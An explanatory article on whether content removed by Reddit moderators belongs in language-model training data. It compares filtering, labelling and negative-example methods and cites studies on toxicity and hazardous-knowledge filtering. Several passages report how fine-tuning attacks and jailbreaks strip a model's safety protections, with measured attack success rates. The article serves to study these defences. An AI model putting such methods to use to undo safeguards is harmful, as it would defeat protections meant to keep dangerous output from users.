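# Should content removed by moderators be used to train language models?

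## What moderators remove and how it can enter training

Content moderators decide which posts and comments stay public on an online platform and remove the rest. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text, some of it from discussion forums. People who assemble these collections have to decide what to do with material that moderators have removed.

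A post or comment is "removed" when a moderator or moderation bot takes it out of public view, and "deleted" when its author takes it down. Most of the research concerns Reddit, a site of many thousands of user-run forums called subreddits, because moderation there leaves more public traces than usual.

### Who removes text, and for what

Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q4 2023)*, a filing with the state of California, describes a site-wide content policy and, beneath it, rules that each subreddit's volunteer moderators write and enforce. Reddit's own staff, known as admins, also remove content. Reddit reports that moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments between July and December 2025, while users created 2.2 billion. Some of the removed content broke no site-wide rule and was just off-topic or badly formatted. Spam accounted for 54% of what admins removed.

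Automated systems handled 68.6% of moderator removals. The best known is AutoModerator, a bot that searches for words, phrases or patterns listed by a subreddit's moderators, without understanding what the text means. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), a study of the public moderation logs of 24 subreddits, describes a comment that AutoModerator removed under a ban on transgender topics because it contained the word "entrenched" and the letters "tren" were on the bot's list. Reddit's newer Rules Hub uses large language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a rule, and moderators choose whether it flags the post or removes it (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). More than 700 communities had tested it by August 2026, so a growing number of removals may reflect a language model's interpretation of a rule.

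Moderators and bots remove content for many reasons. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million removal explanations from 2021 to 2025. These are the messages that tell users why their content was removed, and bots posted 86% of them. About half cited a problem with the account, which was too new, unverified, or short of karma, Reddit's running tally of the votes a user has received. Another 17% concerned formatting, and only about 1% concerned harmful or illegal content. Because account problems are unrelated to what a post says, the posts removed for them could include good answers.

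That 1% is a share of only the removals that came with an explanation, and moderators may well remove the worst material without one. It also relies on a keyword search to sort the reasons, which is a blunt method. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2021) found that 55% of the removed comments in its dataset had broken rules against incivility or hate speech. The dataset drew on at most 500 recent comments from each moderator account and kept only those that cited a specific rule, so a bot that turns away millions of new accounts would barely affect the result. The two figures therefore cover different sets of removals. Even by the higher one, nearly half of the removals were for something else, such as spam, formatting or going off-topic.

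Some removed comments were acceptable even by local standards. When moderators remove a comment, the replies sometimes disappear with it. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, collected 4.6 million removed comments and set aside more than a million, nearly a quarter, because they were replies to other removed comments and might have been removed for that reason alone. Moderators also remove whole threads. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues read, almost 40% of comments appeared because moderators had put the entire conversation under review.

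What remains reflects norms, the standards of behaviour, written or unwritten, that a community enforces. Some are close to universal. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert trained a separate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) on the removals of each of 100 subreddits, then looked for comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers would remove. These included racist and homophobic slurs, personal attacks and pornographic links, but also complaints about moderators and, depending on the subreddit, political opinions for or against Donald Trump. Other norms are local. Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) note in *Multilingual Content Moderation* that users may give medical advice on r/askdocs but not on r/bodyweightfitness.

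### How a language model learns from text

Developers train a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses by far the most text. The model reads a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of these steps, the model can continue almost any kind of text. The procedure itself does not separate good writing from bad, so the model learns to fluently produce whatever is common in its training text, whether that is recipes, slurs or spam links.

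Post-training comes after pretraining and uses much smaller sets of examples and ratings to shape how the model answers. At this stage, developers teach the model to refuse some requests, such as a request for help stalking someone. This training can also make the model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Removed text can enter either stage, as training text in pretraining or as examples of unwanted behaviour in post-training.

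Before pretraining, developers usually clean the collection. Leaving out chosen documents or words is called filtering. To filter abusive language, developers usually use a toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate, typically between 0 and 1, of how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. They pick a threshold and remove what scores above it. The choice of threshold greatly affects how much is removed. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open pretraining collection of three trillion tokens, compares two thresholds on web text. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29% and 35%.

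### How removed text reaches a training set, or misses it

Whether removed content enters training data depends mostly on when it was collected. Developers get much of their text from web crawls, in which a program visits pages and saves what it finds there. A crawl saves a comment only if it reaches the page before a moderator removes the comment. On Reddit, a later crawl finds the word "[removed]" in place of the comment's text. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert report that moderators act on most violations within 24 hours of posting. A crawl weeks later will therefore find mostly moderated pages, so much removed text is missing from web collections even though nobody decided to exclude it.

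Archives, by contrast, copy posts soon after publication. Researchers have most often used Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit posts and comments, but it is incomplete. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) warns that it can miss comments that their authors or moderators take down very quickly. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), which used a copy covering 2011 to 2020, notes that comments removed by moderators show only the "[removed]" marker.

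When Park and colleagues built the NORMVIO dataset, they could not recover the text of about half the removed comments they looked for. They collected the 500 most recent comments by each moderator of the 100,000 most popular subreddits. To identify why comments were removed, they selected moderators' replies that cited a rule by number ("this comment violates Rule 2") or quoted it exactly. They then retrieved the conversation leading up to each removed comment and searched the Pushshift archive for the missing text. They recovered 20,137 removed comments, but another 20,727 were not in the archive. They added 31,875 conversations that moderators had left alone, matched by post and length, for a total of about 52,000 threads from some 3,200 subreddits.

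The archive misses a minority of comments overall, but it had lost half of the removed ones in this sample. The loss is unlikely to be random, because comments that disappear within seconds are the hardest to archive and bots remove comments fastest. The surviving half probably includes a disproportionate share of comments that human moderators took some time to find.

Researchers who want fuller coverage have to record comments as they are posted. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert saved Reddit's public stream of new comments from May 2016 to March 2017. They retrieved each comment again a day after it was posted, and if the text had been replaced with "[removed]", they looked up the original in their log. The marker also let them exclude comments that users had deleted themselves. They missed comments removed after that check. After discarding replies, bot warnings, non-English forums and small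 subreddits, they published 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits, and later studies still use that dataset.

Moderation logs are another source. Some subreddits invite an account called publicmodlogs, which publicly reposts their moderators' actions. The logs that *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) tabulates contain 5,685 comment removals and 3,374 approvals, alongside bans, locked threads and edits to the rules. Approvals are valuable because they show that a moderator looked at a comment and let it stand, whereas a moderator may never have seen an ordinary surviving comment. The logs also show disputed cases, in which two or more moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions. But few communities opt in, and Alipour and colleagues describe the 24 in their study as mainly political and controversial. Only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments came with a reason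 that could be interpreted.

Developers may discard removed text even when an archive contains it. Dolma's Reddit portion, 80 billion tokens, came from Pushshift, and its makers discarded everything marked as deleted by its author or removed by a moderator, along with all text from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits. They also dropped comments with fewer than 3 votes or under 500 characters. Comments in NORMVIO average 34 words, so the length rule would have excluded most comments like these even if no moderator had removed them.

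### The possible answers

A developer who does hold removed text, and knows that it was removed, has four broad choices.

- Leave it out of pretraining. Dolma's makers did this.
- Keep it unmarked, so that the model learns from it as from any other text. This also happens by accident, whenever a crawler gets there before the moderator.
- Keep it with a label. In conditional training, each text carries a tag for its quality or harmfulness, and the model learns what tends to follow each tag. The developer can later ask for text of the "good" kind while the model still knows what the other kind looks like.
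- Use the decisions to teach norms. Here the pair matters more than the text: this comment came down in this community, that one stayed, and the model learns to tell them apart.

Developers can combine these approaches. They might keep removed comments out of pretraining but use them in post-training as examples of what a community rejects, or they might drop the spam and label the insults. The same "[removed]" marker covers a slur, a referral link and a post from a week-old account, so it would be odd to treat them all the same way.

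Some moderation tools already learn from moderators' decisions. Reddit's harassment filter is a large language model trained on moderators' actions and on content that Reddit's own tools and staff had removed, according to support text that Android Authority quoted in 2024. Researchers also test whether models can predict removals. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares 106,937 posts that moderators removed from r/Jokes with 184,774 that they kept. For general-purpose models, the closest method is *ComPO* (2024), which tunes a model to the tastes of particular subreddits. It infers those tastes from upvotes rather than removals, and a comment can be unpopular without breaking any rule.

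### Classifier labels and moderators' decisions

Most experiments that compare models trained with and without objectionable text select that text with a toxicity or safety classifier rather than using moderators' decisions. Classifiers are practical because they can score a trillion tokens, far more than moderators could review, but they select very different material than moderators do.

Ye and colleagues measured how often the comments that moderators remove are offensive. They collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits over three weeks; in the English subreddits, moderators removed about 1.8%. The team averaged the scores of three offensive-language classifiers on the removed comments, and 82.4% came out as not offensive. One of these, which scored 0.01, pointed readers of r/minecraft to someone's Instagram account, presumably as self-promotion. The team also labelled 1,238 comments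 by hand, in four languages, and judged about 28% of the removed comments offensive, compared with about 20% of those that moderators had kept, which is a small difference if removal is meant to indicate toxicity.

Park and colleagues ran a similar check with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. They tuned its threshold separately for each type of rule, which favoured the classifier, but it still missed 42% of the violations in NORMVIO.

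A toxicity filter would thus leave most removed comments in the collection and take out some that moderators had chosen to keep. If an experiment finds that filtering by toxicity score makes a model safer or clumsier, that result applies directly to toxic text, including the toxic part of what moderators remove. It provides little evidence about the off-topic posts, spam and posts from new accounts that they also remove.

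No one appears to have published an experiment that pretrains a language model on content that moderators removed individually. The closest is HateBERT, which *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) summarises. HateBERT's developers took BERT, an older language model used mainly for classifying text, and continued its pretraining on 43 million tokens from subreddits that Reddit had banned for hateful, offensive or abusive content. Because a ban covers a whole community, the training text includes harmless comments as well as abusive ones.

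## The case for leaving removed text out

The simplest argument for leaving removed text out is that a model does not learn habits from comments it was not trained on. There is some evidence that models reproduce the tone of their training data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with their own model, which was trained on a cleaned collection of web text called C4. An earlier team had estimated that 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents were toxic, against 0.6% of C4. Without a prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic passage in 33% of batches of 25, and the C4 model did so in 16%. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

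A developer could instead use post-training to teach the model not to write such things. People who favour filtering think this mostly hides the problem. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. If that is right, anyone who can train the model a little more can remove the wrapper. The paper also reports that attackers can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter them and the developer can never recall them.

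Further training can remove a model's protections even when nobody intends it to. O'Brien and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia articles to fine-tune models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. The protection quickly wore off. Models that had never been trained on the harmful material did not learn it from the Wikipedia articles.

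Users cannot freely retrain a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but they can write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that retraining attacks and jailbreaks both work because abilities a model gains in pretraining are extremely hard to remove. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, use this argument against labelling too, since a jailbreak might still draw out harmful text that the model was trained on with a warning tag.

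Moderators removed only about 1.8% of comments in the English subreddits that Ye and colleagues followed, so a developer who leaves the removed comments out of training data gives up very little text.

### How filtering works

When an archive records which comments moderators removed, developers can filter it just by deleting those comments. Most web text has no such record, so developers train a classifier to find the unwanted text.

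1. **Label a sample.** People or a strong language model mark some documents as wanted or unwanted. O'Brien and colleagues used 198,184 documents, some labelled by biology experts and some by a language model.
2. **Train a classifier on the labels.** It has to be small, because it may need to read trillions of words.
3. **Set a threshold.** The classifier gives each document a score, and the developer decides how high a score is too high.
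4. **Drop what scores above the threshold,** and pretrain the model from scratch on the rest.

The third step involves a trade. Suppose a collection holds 100,000 comments, of which 2,000 are abusive, and a developer tries two thresholds. (These numbers are invented.)

| Threshold | Abusive comments dropped | Good comments dropped | Abusive comments left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,200 | 500 | 800 |
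| 0.3 | 1,800 | 7,000 | 200 |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 catches 600 more abusive comments but loses 6,500 more good ones, or about eleven good comments for each bad one. Recall, the share of bad text that the filter catches, rises from 60% to 90%, while precision, the share of dropped text that was bad, falls from 71% to 20%. Whether that is worth it depends on the harm the text could do. A developer might accept the loss to keep out instructions for a nerve agent, but probably not to keep out swearing.

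Filtering takes little computing compared with training the model. O'Brien and colleagues designed a pipeline that first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of documents pass this check, and a classifier is run only on the rest. This filtering used 0.83% as much computing as the training.

A classifier's test score can apparently be a poor guide to how well it filters training data, and the only sure way to find out is to train a model on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic built several classifiers to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, did best on a test set of documents written by a language model. But when they added it as a second check behind a smaller classifier and trained a model on the remaining text, that model did slightly better on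 questions about weapons than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that the test documents were too unlike real web pages.

### Filtering toxic text

Welbl and colleagues ran that kind of test on toxicity in 2021. They scored the C4 documents with Perspective. For each of three thresholds, they removed the documents that scored above it and trained a model on the rest. Each model had 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. The researchers then gave each model the openings of web sentences, generated 25 continuations for each opening, and counted how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

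| Threshold for dropping a document | Documents kept | Toxic continuation after a toxic opening | Toxic continuation after a harmless opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Each increase in filtering produced a less toxic model, and human raters also judged the filtered models' writing less toxic. This is good evidence that models reproduce the kind of text they are trained on. It is weaker evidence that filtering solves the problem, because a model trained on the least toxic fifth of the data still produced toxic text after 41% of toxic prompts. A toxic prompt sets the tone, and the words needed to continue it probably occur in plenty of civil text.

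The strictest filter also made the model worse. The model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered one less than a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so most of what the filter removed cannot have been abusive. Dropping 2% of forum comments is a far smaller cut, and there is no reason to expect it to do this much damage.

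Lowering the scores further might not have achieved much beyond reducing the classifier's false alarms. After strong filtering, human raters disagreed with Perspective's scores for most of the continuations rated above 0.75, and many of the false alarms simply mentioned a group of people, such as gay men.

Welbl and colleagues also tried an alternative that discards no training text. They had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations, and a second classifier picked an acceptable one or, if there was none, the least toxic. Toxic output after toxic openings fell to 31%, lower than with the strictest training filter. Using both methods reduced it to 8%. Checking the output seems better for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the check, so the argument for changing the training data still applies there.

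### Filtering dangerous knowledge

The strongest results for filtering come from a different kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models with little knowledge of biological weapons. They measured this with questions on related but harmless science, such as which mutations appeared when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter used a word list without a classifier and dropped every document the list flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

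The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the biology questions, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers on the missing topics. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the best post-training protections had.

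O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. The researchers think an attacker's real obstacle would be finding good material to train on, because the research dataset they used and its test questions had cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a paper's abstract containing the answer, the models used it. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

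Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. They trained pairs of models on equal amounts of text, one with and one without the documents that their classifier scored above 0.939. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the accuracy above chance, with no significant loss on general knowledge, prose or code. Accuracy was low even without filtering, which limits how large the drop could be. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

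Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents from training data with removing individual tokens. Their models, of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn anything dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology. For one set of models, they removed every document that a classifier labeled medical. For another, the classifier labeled individual tokens, and the training program replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict. The second method could keep a news story about a farm while removing its sentence on salmonella.

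Researchers who filtered medical text out of training data measured success as a compute slowdown, meaning how many times less computing an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 times when they dropped whole documents and more than 7,000 times when they removed individual tokens. The models trained without medical tokens scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and wrote things like "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". For the same loss of medical ability, they also kept more of their ability in biology than models trained without whole documents.

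The gap exists partly because models learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. A filter that judges whole documents keeps such fragments whenever the rest of the page looks harmless.

The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are hundreds of times larger than those tested. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses.

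Document filtering looks weaker in Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning test. They compared filtered models with one that was trained on everything and then put through "unlearning", a kind of post-training meant to erase a subject. To recover its medical ability, the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, but the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much. This is somewhat at odds with the much larger advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for dropping documents. The studies used different attacks and post-training methods, and medicine is probably much harder to keep out of web text than the details of virus engineering. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to over-filter, while Rathi and Radford tuned their classifier to balance precision against recall.

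On a forum, a moderator's decision usually covers one comment of a few dozen words, so a developer can drop that comment and keep the rest of the conversation. Some similar material would remain, however, in replies that quote the removed comment and in comments that no moderator saw.

### From weapons to insults

Much of this may not carry over to rude or rule-breaking text. O'Brien and colleagues took up the question because their results seemed to conflict with those of other researchers. They tested models that another team had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few harmful examples could still get them to produce harmful output.

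O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. Knowing how to alter a virus, they suggest, requires precise facts that appear in few documents, and a model that was not trained on those documents cannot work the facts out from others. Being rude requires no such facts. Rathi and Radford make a compatible point about vocabulary. Removing toxic text still leaves the words used in insults, because they also appear in harmless text, whereas removing medical text leaves hardly any medical words.

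If they are right, the case for exclusion is strong for only a small part of what moderators remove. It fits instructions for making a weapon or a drug well, but harmful or illegal content made up only about 1% of the removals that Zhou and colleagues could classify. A developer worried about such instructions would also need a filter that finds them everywhere, including on sites with no moderators. Producing slurs or harassment is a propensity, so leaving out examples should make a model somewhat less likely to do it unprompted, as Welbl and colleagues found, but a determined user could probably still get the model to do it.

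Much of the other removed text is neither knowledge nor propensity in this sense. Spam is worth dropping because it is badly written and teaches little, and the same may be true of badly formatted posts. None of these arguments is a reason to leave out a sensible answer that a bot removed because the account was a week old. Because posts are removed for such different reasons, removal is also a noisy label, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering quickly becomes less effective as labels get noisier.

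### What developers do

Developers do filter their training data, though they have become less willing to say how. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews 55 technical reports on English language models and their training data. It sorts the approaches into eight kinds, from relying on trusted sources such as Wikipedia, as BERT's makers did, to blocking listed web addresses. Developers used a toxicity classifier for four of the models or model families in its table, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and word lists or similar rules for three. According to the paper, Meta detected toxic text for Llama 3 without removing it and used the information later in development.

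Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harm for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, though their developers may still have filtered the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say publicly that they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but that none explains exactly what it removed, how much, or whether the filtering worked. Stranisci and Hardmeier found recent reports vaguer than those of a few years ago, and few developers now release the scripts others would need to repeat the filtering.

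Two reports with more detail suggest that developers spend most of their filtering effort on quality. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company started with about 101 trillion tokens of English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion, applying rules on features such as document length left 15 trillion, and a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion. These steps would probably remove a spam post even if nobody knew that a moderator had already taken it down.

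Reflection AI also found that quality rules can discard a lot of useful text. It had built separate collections of web pages on mathematics, code and science, and calculated that a standard set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each. Equations and code do not look like ordinary prose. Subreddit formatting rules could mislead a developer in the same way, since a post in the wrong format for one forum may still be good text.

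To reduce harm, the company filtered sexual and other "not safe for work" material out of its pretraining data and removed sensitive personal information. It leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future models, and relies on post-training to cover all the harms in its safety policy.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a model for businesses, describes a similar division. Cohere first dropped websites known for child sexual exploitation or sexual content, then used a classifier to remove low-quality text, including more sexual content. Cohere also lists violence and hate, misinformation and self-harm among its main safety concerns, but the report mentions no pretraining filter for them. Instead, Cohere teaches the model in post-training to give factual information about them while refusing to produce anything that encourages or enables harm.

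## The case for keeping it with a label

Filtering out a text discards any useful information in it, along with an example from which the model could learn what unwanted text looks like. Keeping the text and labeling it as unwanted should avoid both losses, provided the model learns to write insults or scams only after that label.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argue that filtering out everything undesirable wastes text that developers need, and that less varied training data can make a model less robust. Moderators remove so few forum comments that leaving them out would waste little text. The concern about robustness matters more, because users will send a chatbot insults, scams and threats. It may handle these better if its training included examples of them, though researchers disagree about how much that helps.

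### How conditional training works

Conditional training puts a tag in front of the training text and raises p(text | tag), the probability the model assigns to the text given that tag, whereas ordinary pretraining raises p(text), the probability without a tag. Korbak and colleagues did conditional training in three steps.

1. A classifier scored every sentence in the training data.
2. The training program put a "good" tag before each sentence that scored well enough and a "bad" tag before every other sentence.
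3. After training, the researchers started each piece of writing with the good tag, so that the model generated from p(text | good).

A model can often tell from context what kind of text it is continuing, so it may not be obvious why a tag should help. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain it with a formula. Without a tag, the model has to guess the kind of text, and its prediction is a weighted average:

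p(next word | context) = p(next word | context, good) × p(good | context) + p(next word | context, bad) × p(bad | context)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thread has turned nasty and the untagged model assigns a 70% probability to the text being bad. An insult comes next 30% of the time in bad text and 1% of the time in good text. The model will then write an insult with probability 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 21%. With the good tag, the model doesn't have to infer which kind of text it is continuing, so the probability falls to 1%.

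In practice, nasty threads rarely continue with a sentence tagged "good", so the model trains on few examples of that combination, and the context may still make insults more likely.

### From toxicity tokens to whole training runs

Castillo and colleagues trace tags of this kind to models such as CTRL, from 2019, whose developers tagged text with its source, including the subreddit it came from.

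Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tried toxicity labels in *RealToxicityPrompts*, with little success. They trained OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, putting a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token in front of a random sample of them. Then they gave it the openings of web sentences, generated 25 continuations of each under the nontoxic token, and recorded the highest Perspective toxicity score for each opening. After toxic openings, this score averaged 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the original GPT-2. Further training on only the non-toxic documents lowered it to 0.57, so at this point leaving toxic text out looked much better than labelling it.

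Korbak and colleagues had better results when they tagged each sentence from the start of training. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, and the average toxicity score of the models' unprompted writing fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, but in the toxicity experiment the tagged model was less toxic than the filtered one, and its predictions were closer to GPT-3's, which the researchers used as a rough measure of general ability. The tagged model also matched an ordinary one at guessing the last word of a passage.

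Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models that were half or nine-tenths of the way through training and used tags for the rest. Both ended up more toxic than the model trained with tags throughout, so timing may explain part of Gehman and colleagues' weak result. Another likely reason is that Gehman and colleagues tagged whole documents, whereas Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence worked substantially better.

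Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, replaced the special tokens with plain English. They scored passages of 2,000 tokens for toxicity with Perspective and added a line such as "This is a toxic post" to most of those above 0.5, and a non-toxic version to most of those below 0.1. About 65% of passages got no label. For comparison, they trained other models on filtered data, with the toxic passages swapped for harmless ones. They measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Filtering cut this rate by 17% and labels cut it by 61%, averaged over models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. With 8.3 billion parameters, the cuts were about 20% and 70%.

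Almost all of that gain came from putting the non-toxic instruction in front of the prompt. Without it, the reduction shrank by 54 percentage points to about 7%, less than filtering achieved. A model trained with labels has still learned to write toxic text, and without the instruction it will apparently do so about as readily as an ordinary model.

The tag may not be needed forever. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes training models with each document's web address in front of it, then dropping the addresses in the last part of training so that the models can work without them. A developer who did this with a harmfulness tag would presumably have to use only acceptable text in the last part, or the model would learn to write harmful text without a tag.

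### Negative examples

Conditional training raises the probability of an insult when the bad tag comes before it. Labelled bad text is therefore not a "negative example" in the strict sense, which is a text whose probability training lowers, though people sometimes call it that.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) describes a simple way to use negative examples. For each unwanted word, the training program raises log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that word. This value is about −2.3 when p is 0.9 and about −0.1 when p is 0.1, so raising it means making the word less likely.

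Korbak and colleagues trained a model to avoid sentences that scored as toxic by penalising every word in them. The model resisted hostile prompts better than any other they trained, by a wide margin, but it became very poor at guessing the last word of a passage. When they used the same method against leaks of personal information, it produced the least resistant model. One likely problem is that the penalty also falls on harmless words that a model needs, such as "you", "are" and "an" in "you are an idiot".

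Developers more often use negative examples in post-training, as preference data. They give the model a prompt with two answers, one marked as better, and a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *The CRINGE Loss* (2022) distinguishes these ranked pairs from examples labelled simply as good or bad. A removed forum comment on its own is only a bad example. To make a ranked pair, a developer also needs a comment that moderators left up in reply to the same post, and even then the surviving comment may not be the better answer.

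Negative examples can also go into pretraining. *DETER* (2026) combines them with filtering, using medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It points out that when the classifier misses a document, the model learns from it as ordinary text, and the document is also left out of the negative examples meant to counteract that learning.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, compared labels directly with preference training. They further trained finished chat models on biology papers, with a tag before each sentence that scored as hazardous. Then they taught the models to refuse hazardous questions unless the tag was present. The table gives the results for a 14-billion-parameter model. A good method scores low in the middle column and high in the right one.

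| Method | Correct on hazardous biology questions | Correct on general and related questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Tags plus refusals | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| DPO, with refusals as the better answers | 37.5% | 44.9% |
| Best unlearning method | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Labels did far better here than DPO and somewhat better than unlearning. But Lee and colleagues assume the company keeps the model on its own servers and controls the tag, so the result doesn't apply when someone has downloaded the model.

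### The Safety Pretraining experiments

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of labels in pretraining. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on data that included educational web pages, mathematics and code. Two classifiers scored each web document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the researchers used the higher score.

A language model rewrote harmful documents that scored 1 to 3, adding context and warnings. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why. The researchers also had a model turn these dialogues into moral lessons, written like web articles.

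The label was a warning tag. The researchers inserted it at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of the text's length, and never in safe text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% worked best.

The model predicts this tag like any other token as it writes, whereas someone has to set the good and bad tags that Korbak and colleagues used. The tag's probability can therefore be used to detect unsafe text. Because the tag fills 5% of positions in unsafe text, the model should give it a probability of roughly 5% when writing something clearly unsafe, and close to zero in safe text.

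Maini and colleagues changed beam search to use the alarm. Beam search generates text by developing several candidate continuations at once and keeping the most probable. The modified version, Safe Beam Search, repeats four steps.

1. Extend each candidate by one token, in several different ways.
2. For each extended candidate, calculate the probability that the warning tag would come next.
3. Drop the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
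4. From the other half, keep the candidates that are most probable as text.

Suppose the text so far is "The dog next door barks all night, so I will" and the search keeps two candidates. (The numbers are invented, and each candidate is a few words long rather than one token.)

| Candidate | Probability as text | Probability of the tag next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "poison it" | 0.40 | 0.040 | Dropped |
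| "scream at its owner" | 0.30 | 0.012 | Dropped |
| "talk to its owner" | 0.20 | 0.001 | Kept, ranked first |
| "buy some earplugs" | 0.10 | 0.002 | Kept, ranked second |

Ordinary beam search would have kept the candidates involving poison and screaming. The example also shows a weakness of always dropping half the candidates. Screaming at a neighbour is rude but hardly dangerous, and the search drops it only because two other candidates have lower tag probabilities. If all four candidates had involved poison, the search would have kept two of them.

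The researchers then gave every model the same kind of post-training, including examples of refusals, after which all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. But the models differed greatly after being fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The table shows each model's attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests it complied with, after the mathematics training. Each row from the third on adds something to the one above.

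| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags and Safe Beam Search added | About 8% |

Training on only the safest documents made the model slightly worse than training on everything, for reasons researchers still dispute. Everything Maini and colleagues added after that helped. General ability hardly changed. The model trained on raw data averaged 42.8% on standard tests, and the model with moral lessons averaged 42.9%. The researchers also found no increase in over-refusal.

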